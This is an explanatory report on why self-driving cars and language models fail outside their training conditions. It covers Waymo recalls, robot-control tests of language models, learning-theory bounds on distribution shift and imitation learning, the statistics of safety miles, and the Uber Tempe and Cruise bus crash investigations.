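# How self-driving cars and language models fail outside the conditions they were trained on

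## What "outside the training domain" means for a car and for a language model

Self-driving cars and large language models both run on neural networks, programs that learn most of their behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Both work well in a wide range of situations but sometimes fail in those that their training covered thinly or not at all. On 20 April 2026, an empty robotaxi belonging to Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, detected possibly impassable flood water on a 40 mph road and drove on at reduced speed, according to Waymo's account to the US road-safety regulator in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The flood washed the car into a creek, according to Texas Public Radio's *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio* (2026). Seven months later, in the tests behind Artificial Analysis'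 *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), leading language models steered a simulated robot through household chores, and none of them got any laundry into the washing machine.

These systems otherwise do well. Tsui (2026) reports in *ML at Waymo* that the fleet had driven more than 170 million miles without a human driver by the end of 2025, with 82% to 92% fewer crashes, depending on the type of crash, than an average human driver would have had over the same distance. In the robot tests, the best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded every time at playing a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a conveyor cart. It was not obvious in advance that laundry would be harder than these tasks.

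A system's *training domain* is the range of situations represented in the data and practice it learned from. Whether the flood or the laundry was outside that domain depends on how developers build each system and what they train it on.

### The parts of a driverless car

Waymo's driverless cars carry cameras, radar and lidar, which measures the distance to nearby objects by bouncing lasers off them. In the first stage, called perception, software matches the lidar measurements to pixels in the camera images to locate each object in three dimensions. The next stage, prediction, estimates what those objects will do, such as where a cyclist will go. Planning then picks a path for the car using a detailed map.

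In early systems, programmers wrote much of this by hand. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* gives the example of a programmer deciding that the record for each vehicle should hold its type, its speed and whether its turn signal was on. Hand-made records like this keep some details of little use and omit others that turn out to matter.

Waymo's current system learns which information about its surroundings to keep. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes three main parts. A "sensor fusion encoder" quickly identifies objects from camera, lidar and radar data. A slower vision-language model (a language model that also takes images as input), which Waymo trained using Google's Gemini, interprets the scene as a whole. A "world decoder" takes the output of both, predicts what other road users will do and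 generates a path for the car. During training, errors in the decoder's output are used to adjust the other two parts too, so the encoder learns to keep the information that helps the decoder. Tesla and the startup Wayve prefer a single network for the whole task, though Understanding AI suggests that the real difference is probably smaller than the companies' marketing implies.

Training therefore shapes nearly everything between the sensors and the proposed path. Waymo adds a separate onboard layer that checks each path before the car follows it, and its staff limit where and when the cars may operate.

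Waymo trains its driving software in two loops. In simulation, the software earns rewards or penalties for what it does. On real trips, another model flags poor driving, and the company generates better alternatives, trains the software on them and tests the result in simulation. The software has driven billions of miles in simulation, according to Waymo (2026). A car's training domain is therefore much wider than the roads it has driven. It can include events that no Waymo car has ever encountered, if someone thought to simulate them or the simulator produced them anyway.

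People also help while the car is in service. In *remote assistance*, a person elsewhere advises a driverless car without steering it, and that advice can be wrong. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US accident investigator NTSB, describes a case in Austin on 12 January 2026. A Waymo car stopped for a school bus, and its software sent an agent in Michigan a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles passed the same bus. The human adviser is part of the system under study, so the system can fail even when the network does not.

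An *automated driving system*, or ADS, is the hardware and software that does all the driving within set conditions. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the engineering standard that grades automation by level, counts Levels 3 to 5 as ADS. Waymo classes its cars as Level 4, meaning that the system drives, manages its own failures and brings the car to a safe stop with no driver to take over, but only within restricted areas or conditions. These conditions are the system's *operational design domain*, which an SAE wording quoted in ACT Research's *What is Operational Design Domain* describes as the specific conditions in which the designers intend the system to function.

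A car's operational design domain is a written list of the roads, speeds and weather it is approved for, while its training domain is whatever the data happened to contain, which nobody writes down. A car can therefore be inside its approved conditions and still meet something its training barely covered. The two domains also change in different ways. On the day of the flood, Waymo narrowed the approved conditions, using weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from fast roads that might flood. This interim step did not teach the software to stop for deep water. Waymo later filed this step as a *recall*, a formal safety-defect filing with NHTSA. For driverless cars, a recall usually means a software update or a limit on operation, not a trip to a garage.

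### How developers build a language model

A language model is first trained on *next-token prediction*. A token is a word or a piece of one. The network receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.8 gives a penalty of about 0.22, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6. The training software adjusts the network's numerical weights to lower the penalty, and repeats this over an enormous body of text. *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* (Lee, 2026) reports that OpenAI trained GPT-3, its 2020 model, on 300 billion tokens. The resulting model could translate and answer trivia questions without specific training for either task.

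That procedure doesn't reward a model for completing tasks, so developers add this afterwards. OpenAI took two more years to turn its raw model into a usable chatbot, and the field took a couple more to add long reasoning and tool use. Much of the later work is reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, such as fixing a program, and a checker scores the attempt. Training then makes the steps of high-scoring attempts more likely. Because the model learns from its own attempts, a good answer need not resemble anything a person has written.

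To act, a model also needs a *harness*, the software that feeds it observations, stores its notes and carries out its actions. Results can depend heavily on the harness, so a low score may be due to the harness rather than the model. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the same model had a best score of 62.7% on a set of unfamiliar games with a harness that kept only the notes the model chose to write, and 99.9% with one that also preserved its hidden reasoning between moves.

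By 2026, training had spread well beyond text. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes how researchers built Google's 2023 model RT-2. They took a language model that could already handle images and trained it further on 130,000 robot demonstrations, until it output a string of numbers giving the position and rotation of a robot's gripper. General-purpose models have moved in the same direction. OpenAI promotes *GPT-6 Astra* for filling in online forms, updating customer records and testing software on screen. Williams found that Astra can also specify gripper positions directly, though it pauses for seconds at a time between movements.

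All this makes the training domain of a 2026 model hard to state. GPT-3 was trained on text, mostly from the internet, so controlling a robot arm was plainly outside its domain. The leading developers now keep their training data secret, so someone who watches Astra pick up a block cannot tell whether the skill carried over from text, pictures and screen work or whether OpenAI had the model practise on robots. A success is therefore weaker evidence of generalisation than it looks. A failure is also ambiguous, because the model may have practised the task and still failed. The problem is milder for cars, since Waymo publishes its general training method, though not a list of the situations the training covered.

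### Shift, generalisation and brittleness

A distribution can be thought of as a list of every situation a system might meet, with the right response to each and how likely each is to occur. *Distribution shift* is any difference between the distribution a system learned from and the one it meets in use. A change in frequency is enough, so a fleet of cars that moves to a rainier city undergoes a shift even if its training data already included every kind of puddle there.

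A single input is *out of distribution* if the training data do not contain it or make it very unlikely. There is no natural threshold for "very unlikely", and no two camera images are identical, so in a trivial sense every input is new. People usually mean that the input differs from the training data in a way that matters for the right response, though it is often clear only after a failure which differences matter.

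*Generalisation* is good performance on cases that were not in the training data, whether or not they resemble it. Driving safely down an ordinary street for the first time is generalisation, and so is coping with a tsunami. Claims that a system "generalises" or "does not generalise" therefore mean little without a description of how much the new cases differ from the training data.

*Brittleness* is a sharp drop in performance after a change that would cause a competent person little trouble. Failing at something that also defeats most people is not brittleness, however new the situation. One commonly suspected cause is a *shortcut*, a pattern that predicts the right answer in training but is not what makes the answer right. For example, if a driving network saw stopped school buses in training only when other cars had stopped too, it could learn to stop because of the cars rather than the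 bus. It would then fail to stop for a bus when the other cars kept moving.

Failures also differ in which step goes wrong. In a *recognition failure*, the system does not correctly identify what is in front of it. In a *priority failure*, it identifies the hazard but ranks another aim above responding to it. Waymo's account of the flood suggests a priority failure, since the car detected the water and slowed, so it is not clear that more pictures of floods would have helped.

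### Three kinds of novelty

A situation can be new because the input, whether sensor data or text, contains something that hardly ever appeared in training. For a car, deep water across a fast road is a plausible example. Artificial Analysis tested language models on a robot and changed the room, lighting and layout in every scored scene, so the robot's head camera always showed unfamiliar views. Every model still walked the robot to its goal in every navigation trial, so unfamiliar views were probably not the main reason for the failures with the laundry.

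A scene can also be new because it combines familiar things in an unfamiliar way. Waymo gives the example of a vehicle on fire with clear lanes beside it. A car can normally proceed in a clear lane, but here it should take another route or turn round. Waymo offers this as a case where the vision-language model can help, not as a test result. It is hard to collect data on every combination because the number of combinations grows so quickly. Thirty features that can each be present or absent give more than a billion different scenes.

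For language models, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) ran something close to a controlled comparison in *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*. They tested five of Anthropic's Claude models in six everyday situations, first as written hypotheticals and then with the model controlling a simulated robot in the same situations. The models nearly always behaved well in the written versions. With the robot, the small model Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. Knives, toddlers and camera images are all common enough in training material, but it was unusual to have to apply familiar judgement while working out a room through a robot's camera. The researchers found that the models often failed to understand their surroundings, which suggests recognition failure more than bad priorities. They designed the scenes to bring out failures, so 30% is not an estimate of how often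 this would happen in a home.

The remaining kind of novelty is a new rule or aim. When a police officer waves traffic through a red light, drivers must follow the officer instead of the light. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles in November 2026, partly because cars had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. The companion recall, also covered in Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), concerned closed freeway lanes. It fits here too, because a closed lane still looks like a lane but cars temporarily may not use it.

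The language-model counterpart is ARC-AGI-3, the set of games mentioned above, in which the player gets no instructions and has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) scores models on how many actions they need compared with people, so blind trial and error gets a low score. In ARC Prize's *Results*, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 scored 7.78% in July 2026 and its GPT-6.2 scored 100% in November, while an October version of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 5.81%. The claim that language models cannot learn a new game was nearly true in the summer, but by the autumn it was true only of some models.

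Real incidents often combine new inputs with new rules. An officer directing traffic in a rain cape at night presents a new input and also gives a new rule. The distinction still matters because the remedies differ. More training examples may fix failures on new inputs, but a rule that somebody makes up on the spot cannot be in any data set, so the system has to infer it from the situation.

### What counts as far from text prediction

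In this report, a task is *far from text prediction* if its inputs, actions or feedback are not text, or if success depends on a long interaction in which early moves change what comes later. Loading a washing machine meets all of these conditions. ARC-AGI-3 qualifies mainly because it is interactive. Answering even a very hard exam question does not qualify.

The line between text tasks and physical tasks is blurred because a language model always outputs tokens. RT-2's tokens stood for gripper positions, and in the humanoid tests the models wrote and ran code that moved the robot. Such tasks are still far from text because the output's quality depends on its physical effect, not on a reader's judgment.

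A task far from a language model's training may still be within its reach. In August 2025 Anthropic staff who were not roboticists tried a series of tasks with an off-the-shelf robot dog, and the company's best model at the time could not do them alone. Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) report in *Project Fetch* that by June 2026 a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, working without human help, was about 20 times faster than the fastest human team at all the tasks the teams had completed. They add that language models are still a long way from solving robotics. One obstacle that had stopped the older model was working out how to connect to the robot, a computing problem much closer to these models' training than folding a shirt is.

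## What statistical theory says about unfamiliar conditions and about test miles

Developers usually judge a trained system by testing it on cases it did not train on. Learning theory, the branch of statistics that studies learning from examples, describes when a good result on such a test is a reason to trust the system later. The main condition is that the later cases come from the same source as the test cases.

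### The ordinary guarantee

Suppose a developer tests a finished model on 10,000 new cases and it gets 2% of them wrong. If the test cases and all future cases are independent draws from one distribution, the model's long-run error rate is, with 95% confidence, within about 1.4 percentage points of 2%. This follows from Hoeffding's inequality, which gives a margin of √(ln(2/δ) / 2m) for m test cases, where δ is the accepted chance that the long-run rate falls outside the margin. The margin does not depend on how the model works. A related guarantee applies to error measured on the training examples, but its margin is wider for more flexible families of models, because a flexible model can memorise examples without learning anything general.

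The guarantee no longer holds when the distribution changes. Miller, Taori and colleagues point out in *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) that it is often hard or impossible to train a model on exactly the distribution it will encounter, since a kitchen robot has to work in different homes and a car in different cities. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes a racing drone, trained by reinforcement learning, that beat the Swiss champion by half a second, but human champions easily outperformed it once the track changed slightly.

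Even when test conditions match training conditions, the guarantee covers only the average error rate. If one case in 100,000 is a flooded road, getting every flood wrong adds only 0.001 percentage points to a model's error rate. A test of 10,000 cases would probably contain no floods.

### A bound for a changed domain

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, worked out what remains of the guarantee when the two distributions differ. They considered models that answer yes or no, such as a spam filter trained on the email of current users (the source domain) and then given to a new user (the target domain). Leaving aside sampling error, their result is:

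target error ≤ source error + ½d + λ

The source error is how often the model is wrong in the domain it learned from. The divergence, d, measures how different the two domains are for the family of models being considered. Any two models in the family disagree with each other at some rate on source inputs and at some rate on target inputs, and half of d is the largest gap between those two rates for any pair. The best joint error, λ, is the smallest sum of source error and target error that any single model in the family could reach. If one user wants to read the emails that another considers spam, no single filter suits both, so λ is large and training on the first user's mail may not help the second.

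To prove the bound, call the trained model h and the model with the lowest joint error h\*. In the target domain, h can be wrong only where h\* is wrong or where the two disagree. They disagree at most ½d more often in the target domain than in the source domain. In the source domain, they can disagree only where one of them is wrong. So the target error of h is at most its source error, plus ½d, plus λ, the sum of h\*'s errors in the two domains.

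If the source error is 2%, ½d is 30% and λ is 3% (invented figures), the target error is at most 35%. It could still be 2%, so a high bound is not evidence that the error will rise.

Developers can seldom use the bound, because estimating λ requires correct answers from the target domain, and a developer who has those can measure the target error directly. The divergence is easier to estimate because it requires only unlabelled inputs from both domains. Ben-David and colleagues show how to estimate this kind of divergence by training a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. The better the classifier does, the further apart the domains are. But finding the best such classifier is computationally intractable for most families of models, so they use an approximation.

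The ceiling is even less useful for large neural networks. A flexible network can usually tell two domains apart by some difference, such as a slightly different camera, whether or not that difference matters for the task. The divergence is then close to its maximum and the ceiling close to 100%. The full theorem also adds a margin for estimating d from a limited sample, and this margin grows with the family's VC dimension, a standard measure of flexibility. With a VC dimension of one million and a million inputs from each domain, the margin alone is above 20, although an error rate cannot exceed 1. For a situation that nobody foresaw, d cannot be estimated at all, because there are no target inputs to measure.

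### Errors that lead to more errors

When a self-driving car steers badly, it changes what its cameras see a moment later. This breaks the assumption that cases are independent, even if the road is familiar. By contrast, a spam filter that misreads one email does not change the next one.

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) analyses this problem for systems that learn by copying an expert. Let ε be the chance that the system makes a mistake at any one step, measured on the situations the expert gets into, and let T be the number of steps. If mistakes had no after-effects, the expected number would be Tε. But a mistake can put the system in a situation the expert never got into, where it has no examples to copy and may keep making mistakes until the end. The expected number of mistakes can therefore be of the order of T²ε.

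For ε = 0.001 and T = 100, Tε is 0.1 and T²ε is 10. About one run in ten contains a first mistake, and in the worst case that mistake leads to errors on up to 100 steps. The average number of mistakes per run is often lower than 10. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives an exact formula for a simple case where a model predicts each item of a sequence from the one before. In training the previous item is always correct, while in use it is the model's own guess. For these values the formula gives about 4.7 mistakes, which is still 47 times Tε. Next-token prediction has the same structure, since a language model trains on text that people wrote and then continues from its own output.

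Researchers also tested this in a kart-racing video game whose track floats in space. A simple controller learned to steer from a person's laps. According to *An Invitation to Imitation* (Bagnell, 2015), the kart fell off the track about three or four times per lap, and more training data did not fix this. The person's laps were all much alike and contained few examples of recovering from a mistake. In a second game, Super Mario Bros., the expert always jumped well before an obstacle, so the controller trained to imitate the expert often got stuck against one.

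The remedy was a method called DAgger, in which the learner drives, the expert supplies the correct steering at each moment, and the learner then trains on all the data collected so far. After 15 rounds of one lap each, the kart no longer fell off the track. With DAgger, the total cost is guaranteed to be at most uTε, provided that the learner can also keep its error rate down to ε in the situations its own driving leads to. Here u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If u is 1, the cost in the example above is back to 0.1.

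But if a mistake is irreversible, u can be as large as T and the advantage disappears. For example, an expert can do little after taking the wheel of a car that is already in deep water. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) finds that interactive correction cannot improve on plain copying in the worst case.

Later work has made plain copying look better for some tasks and worse for others. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) studied copying with the logarithmic penalty that developers use for next-token prediction. They assumed that the expert always acts the same way in the same situation and that a single network, capable of matching the expert, handles every step. Under those conditions, for a given number of demonstrations, the upper limit on how much reward the copy loses relative to the expert grows only in proportion to T,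 and it does not grow at all if the total reward at stake is fixed. The result shows that the logarithmic penalty controls errors over whole sequences better than a count of mistakes per step suggests, though Ross and Bagnell's T²ε remains the worst case for a given ε. In tests with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the copy did not get worse as tasks got longer.

The theory is less encouraging for movement, where actions such as a steering angle can take any value in a range. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) constructs tasks in which the error of a smooth, deterministic policy trained on demonstrations grows exponentially with the number of steps, even though the physical system by itself dampens disturbances. With discrete choices such as words, the error grows at most polynomially. The exponential growth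 occurs because the policy never learns exactly how its actions affect the system. Two systems can be consistent with the same demonstrations but need different corrections, and a policy that steadies one destabilises the other.

This result also describes a worst case, and the walking robot that Foster and colleagues tested showed no such growth even though its actions were continuous. Simchowitz and colleagues found that the problem shrinks if demonstrations cover a wider range of situations, or if the robot commits to several actions at a time. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) follows up on both remedies. Still, the worst-case result gives one reason a method that works for text might work less well for a robot arm.

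None of these formulas applies directly to Waymo's cars, because they do not learn only by copying. Waymo's two training loops also use the software's own driving, much as interactive correction does, but this helps only with mistakes that occur in simulation or on the road while the company is collecting data.

### Shortcuts, and models that only look alike

The results above treat the model as a black box. Research on shortcuts offers an explanation for what goes wrong inside it. In 2020 Geirhos and colleagues grouped many failures of neural networks under the name *shortcut learning*. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) lists image textures, backgrounds, rare words and doctors' rules of thumb in medical data as possible shortcuts. When several cues predict the answer equally well, networks tend to rely on the simplest, according to research reviewed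 in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024).

A standard test, Waterbirds, consists of pictures of land birds and water birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. In the training pictures, most water birds are over water. A network can therefore do well on average by classifying birds by their background, but it fails on a water bird in a forest. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, 2026) reports 57.3% accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background after ordinary training, compared with 50% for guessing.

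Kumar then altered every training picture slightly. The network changed its answer far more often on the exceptions, apparently because it had fitted them one by one instead of learning a shared rule. When training gave more weight to the pictures found this way, accuracy on the worst combination rose to 80.8%, so the network could evidently learn to use the bird itself.

If the bird and the background both predict the label, ordinary training data doesn't determine which one a model uses. D'Amour and colleagues drew attention to this problem in 2020 under the name *underspecification*. Many different models can fit the training data and score equally well on an ordinary test, but behave differently after a shift. The models may differ only in their random seed, the number that sets a network's starting weights and the order of its training examples.

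Miller and colleagues studied models that detect breast cancer in tissue images from a dataset called Camelyon17. Among models that were 95% accurate on the hospitals they had trained on, accuracy at a new hospital ranged from about 50%, no better than chance, to 95%. Much of the difference between the hospitals' images came from how each hospital stains and photographs tissue. The spread in accuracy remained after averaging the results for each type of model over ten training runs.

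Language models have this problem too. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Oh and colleagues, 2022) cites an experiment by McCoy and colleagues with BERT, an early language model. Copies trained with different random seeds scored about the same on an ordinary test of whether one sentence follows from another, but their scores varied widely on a test designed to defeat shortcuts.

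A developer cannot use the ordinary test score to choose between such models, because it is the same for all of them. The developer needs either data from the new conditions or outside knowledge of which cues will stay reliable there. This is a stronger reason for caution than the domain-shift bound, because researchers have observed these differences in trained models, while the bound only fails to rule them out.

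### How often accuracy carries over

The results of many experiments are less dramatic. Miller and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models, from decades-old statistical methods to large neural networks, and compared each model's accuracy on an ordinary test with its accuracy after a shift. When they plotted one against the other on a scale that stretches differences near 0% and 100%, the points usually fell close to a straight line. The table gives R², the share of the variation in shifted accuracy that the line accounts for.

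| Training data | What changed in the shifted test | R² |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small photographs of objects and animals | A new test set collected in nearly the same way | 0.995 |
| ImageNet, larger photographs | A new test set collected in nearly the same way | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002 to 2013 | Later years, scored on the worst region | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras, models pretrained on ImageNet | Cameras in new places | 0.881 |
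| Wildlife cameras, models trained from scratch | Cameras in new places | 0.536 |

Models can fall on a straight line even when the shift costs them a good deal of accuracy. They keep their order, so the best model on the ordinary test is also the best after the shift. This is good news for developers, because work that improves ordinary performance also improves performance elsewhere. The bound of Ben-David and colleagues gives no reason to expect such regularity. Miller and colleagues call bounds of this kind loose, and the experiments support this description.

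The pattern can also be used to predict models' accuracy on new inputs without labels. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) does this by measuring how often pairs of models agree with each other on those inputs. But *ODP-Bench* (2025), a comparison of methods for making such predictions, found that the methods fail on data sets where strong shortcuts divide the cases into groups, which is where a warning would be most useful.

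Later studies have narrowed the claim. Teney and colleagues re-examined Camelyon17, tracking networks over successive rounds of training. Further training often raised a network's accuracy slightly at the familiar hospitals while lowering it at the new one. Earlier work missed this because it compared only networks with the same amount of training. They also found inverse patterns of varying strength in four of five other data sets. They attribute this to a cue that predicts one thing in training and the opposite after the shift, so the more a model relies on the cue, the worse it does after the shift. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) report in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that wrong labels in the training data, together with many irrelevant features, can also be enough to make the relationship between the two accuracies negative.

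In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked whether the straight line relating ordinary to shifted accuracy is partly a product of averaging. They trained hundreds or thousands of models per data set and searched the shifted test cases for subsets on which the models that did better on the ordinary test did worse. For chest X-rays from a new hospital system, the correlation between ordinary and shifted accuracy was 0.86 over all 71,433 images but −0.60 on a subset of 55,000. The overall correlation was still positive because accuracy on the remaining images rose strongly with ordinary accuracy. Such a subset made up about half the shifted cases in a set of online comments, but only 6% in a set of drawings and photographs.

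A computer search for bad subsets will find some by luck, so the sizes alone prove little. To guard against this, Salaudeen and colleagues checked each subset on models that were not used in the search. The subsets also made some medical sense, because models that were better overall did worse on patients with certain conditions of the lining of the lungs. A separate paper, *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, goes further and argues that the popular tests leave out the harmful shifts they are supposed to measure.

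These experiments suggest that better performance under ordinary conditions predicts fairly well that a model will do better after a mild shift, but does not guarantee improvement on any particular group of cases. A driving system could likewise improve on average while getting worse at something uncommon, though the experiments tested image and text classifiers, not cars.

### What miles without a failure prove

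Testing on the road avoids the problem of a changed domain if the test miles resemble later service, but the rarity of the worst events is still a problem. Suppose a fleet drives n miles without a certain kind of event, such as a death. If the chance of an event in each mile is r, the chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − r)ⁿ, which is very nearly e^(−rn). The 95% upper limit on r is the value at which this chance is 5%. Setting e^(−rn) = 0.05 gives rn = ln 20, or about 3, so the limit is about 3/n. A thousand miles without an event therefore rule out, with 95% confidence, any rate above about three per thousand miles.

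Kalra and Paddock, of the research organisation RAND, applied this reasoning to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Their benchmark was the US death rate in 2013, 1.09 per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate shows that a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it is no worse than human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. At the time, Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles without a death. The 3/n rule puts the upper limit for that record at roughly 230 deaths per 100 million miles, over 200 times the human rate, so the record was too short to show whether the cars' death rate was higher or lower than that of human drivers.

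Showing that a fleet meets a given death rate takes the fewest miles when nobody dies. Kalra and Paddock calculate that estimating a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, during which about 96 people would die. More common events need far less driving. Human drivers had 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles in 2013, and about 4 million miles without an injury would be enough to demonstrate a rate that low. By the end of 2025, Waymo had driven more than 170 million driverless miles, which was more than enough to compare injury rates but still short of the 275 million miles without a death needed to demonstrate the death rate.

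The blog Driverless Future argues for counting fatal crashes instead of deaths, which raises the requirement from 275 million miles to 291 million. That seems right, because the formula assumes independent events and one crash can kill several people. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that RAND and others relied on the normal distribution, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. But the 275 million figure does not use the normal distribution, and the 8.8 billion figure is based on 96 expected deaths, well above the 30 that Kalra and Paddock require for the approximation.

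The formula assumes that every mile is a draw from the same distribution, driven with the same software. A company that updates its software every few weeks and expands to new cities never accumulates 275 million miles under those conditions. It has to argue that the old miles are still relevant, which is reasonable after a small update but less so for a first winter with snow. The result is also an average over the situations the fleet happened to encounter. A dangerous situation that arises on average once in 200 million miles has about a one in four chance of not arising at all in 275 million.

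### The chance of something new

A log of past events can be used to estimate the chance that the next event will be of a new kind. The Good–Turing estimate of this chance is the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the total number of events in the log. I. J. Good published the method in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing.

In an invented example, a fleet has driven 1,000,000 miles, with at most one unusual event in any mile. Its engineers sorted the events into kinds and found that stalled trucks came up hundreds of times, while 20 kinds, including a loose horse and a collapsed awning, came up once each. The estimated chance that the next mile brings a new kind of event is 20 in 1,000,000, or 1 in 50,000. If the fleet drives 100,000 miles tomorrow, the engineers should expect about two new kinds.

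This works because any mile can be taken out of the log and treated as the next mile. Its event would be new only if that kind of event appeared nowhere else in the log, which is true of exactly 20 of the 1,000,000 miles.

The estimate depends on how finely the engineers sort events. If a loose horse at night counts as a different kind of event from a loose horse by day, more kinds will have occurred only once and the estimate will rise. It predicts only how often something new will happen, not whether the car will handle it safely, and many new events will be harmless. Like the 3/n rule, it assumes the next mile comes from the same distribution as the earlier ones. If all 1,000,000 miles were in a desert city, the estimate could be accurate there and far too low for a city where the roads flood.

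## Crash investigations of Uber, Cruise and Tesla vehicles

Crash investigators study what happens when a self-driving car meets something new. They work from sensor logs, video and interviews, and can sometimes reconstruct to a tenth of a second what the software detected and how it responded.

### Uber in Tempe, March 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber was using to test an automated driving system killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The road was dry and had working street lights, and Uber had mapped the route in advance. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), Uber's cars had already driven it about 50,000 times. Uber had recorded 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving cars in autonomous mode. In 33 of them, another vehicle had hit the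 test car. The test car had hit something in only two, once striking a bent post that stuck out into its lane and once a parked car, as the operator steered away from an oncoming vehicle.

The car's radar first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet (107 metres) ahead. The software labelled each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It then used the label and the object's past positions to predict where the object would go.

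| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
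| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

Whenever the software changed an object's label, it discarded the object's past positions. The woman was walking steadily across the road, but the software kept treating her as a new object. It usually predicted that a new object would stay where it was. If it had labeled an object a vehicle or bicycle for long enough to build up some history, it predicted that the object would travel along its lane.

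The software never labelled her as a pedestrian, and even the right label might not have been enough for it to predict that she would cross. Uber had not included crossing the road among the possible goals the software considered for pedestrians away from a crosswalk. The software could still predict a crossing from a person's speed and direction, but only if it kept labelling them as a pedestrian for long enough.

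Uber limited the car's automatic braking to 7 m/s² and allowed it to increase by no more than 5 m/s² each second. Within those limits, the car needed roughly 42 metres to stop from nearly 45 mph, so to avoid the crash it had to start braking about 2.1 seconds before impact. At that moment the software predicted that a bicycle would stay in the next lane.

When the software predicted a collision, 1.2 seconds before impact, it delayed braking for one second. Uber called this "action suppression" and had added it because false alarms might otherwise make the car brake violently. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the car did not alert the operator when it began. By the end of the second, even the hardest permitted braking could not prevent the crash. Uber had designed the software to brake hard only if that would prevent a collision,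 not to make one less severe. The car therefore sounded an alert and began to slow gradually, and it hit the woman at 39 mph.

The operator in the driver's seat was supposed to catch such errors. Her phone was streaming a television show, and she looked down about six seconds before the crash and up again about one second before it. When police recreated the scene, an officer driving the same car could see a person standing there from 637 feet away. The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It said that Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators, Arizona's lax oversight of testing, and the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs also contributed.

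Uber had removed two other protections. The previous autumn it had cut the crew of each car from two people to one. It also switched off Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own software was driving, because the two sets of radar could interfere with each other and the brakes could not prioritize between commands from the two systems. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. In the simulations, Volvo's braking avoided hitting her in 17 cases and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed that its sensors worked perfectly, so the real system might have done worse.

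The scene was largely familiar to people, but the software's designers had not provided for it. Operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers during autonomous driving, and Uber's training course used motorised dummies to prepare them for this. Uber therefore knew that people crossed away from crosswalks, and its approved conditions did not exclude roads where they might. A person walking beside a bicycle may also have been hard for the software to label, because she had features of two categories.

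### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

On 23 March 2023, a driverless car run by Cruise, the robotaxi company owned by General Motors, hit the back of a San Francisco city bus. The bus had two sections connected by a flexible joint, and the rear section was directly ahead of the car. The Drive reports that the car predicted the bus's position from the front section, which the car could no longer see.

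Cruise told NHTSA that its software could, in rare circumstances, wrongly predict the "unique movements" of articulated vehicles. The company updated its whole fleet within two days. Its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* on the bus crash lists no other collisions from the same problem. The recall covered 300 vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *GM Recalls 300 Self-Driving Vehicles to Update Software After Crash* (2023). Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, called the incident unique but said the company did not expect its cars to hit the back of a city bus "under any conditions".

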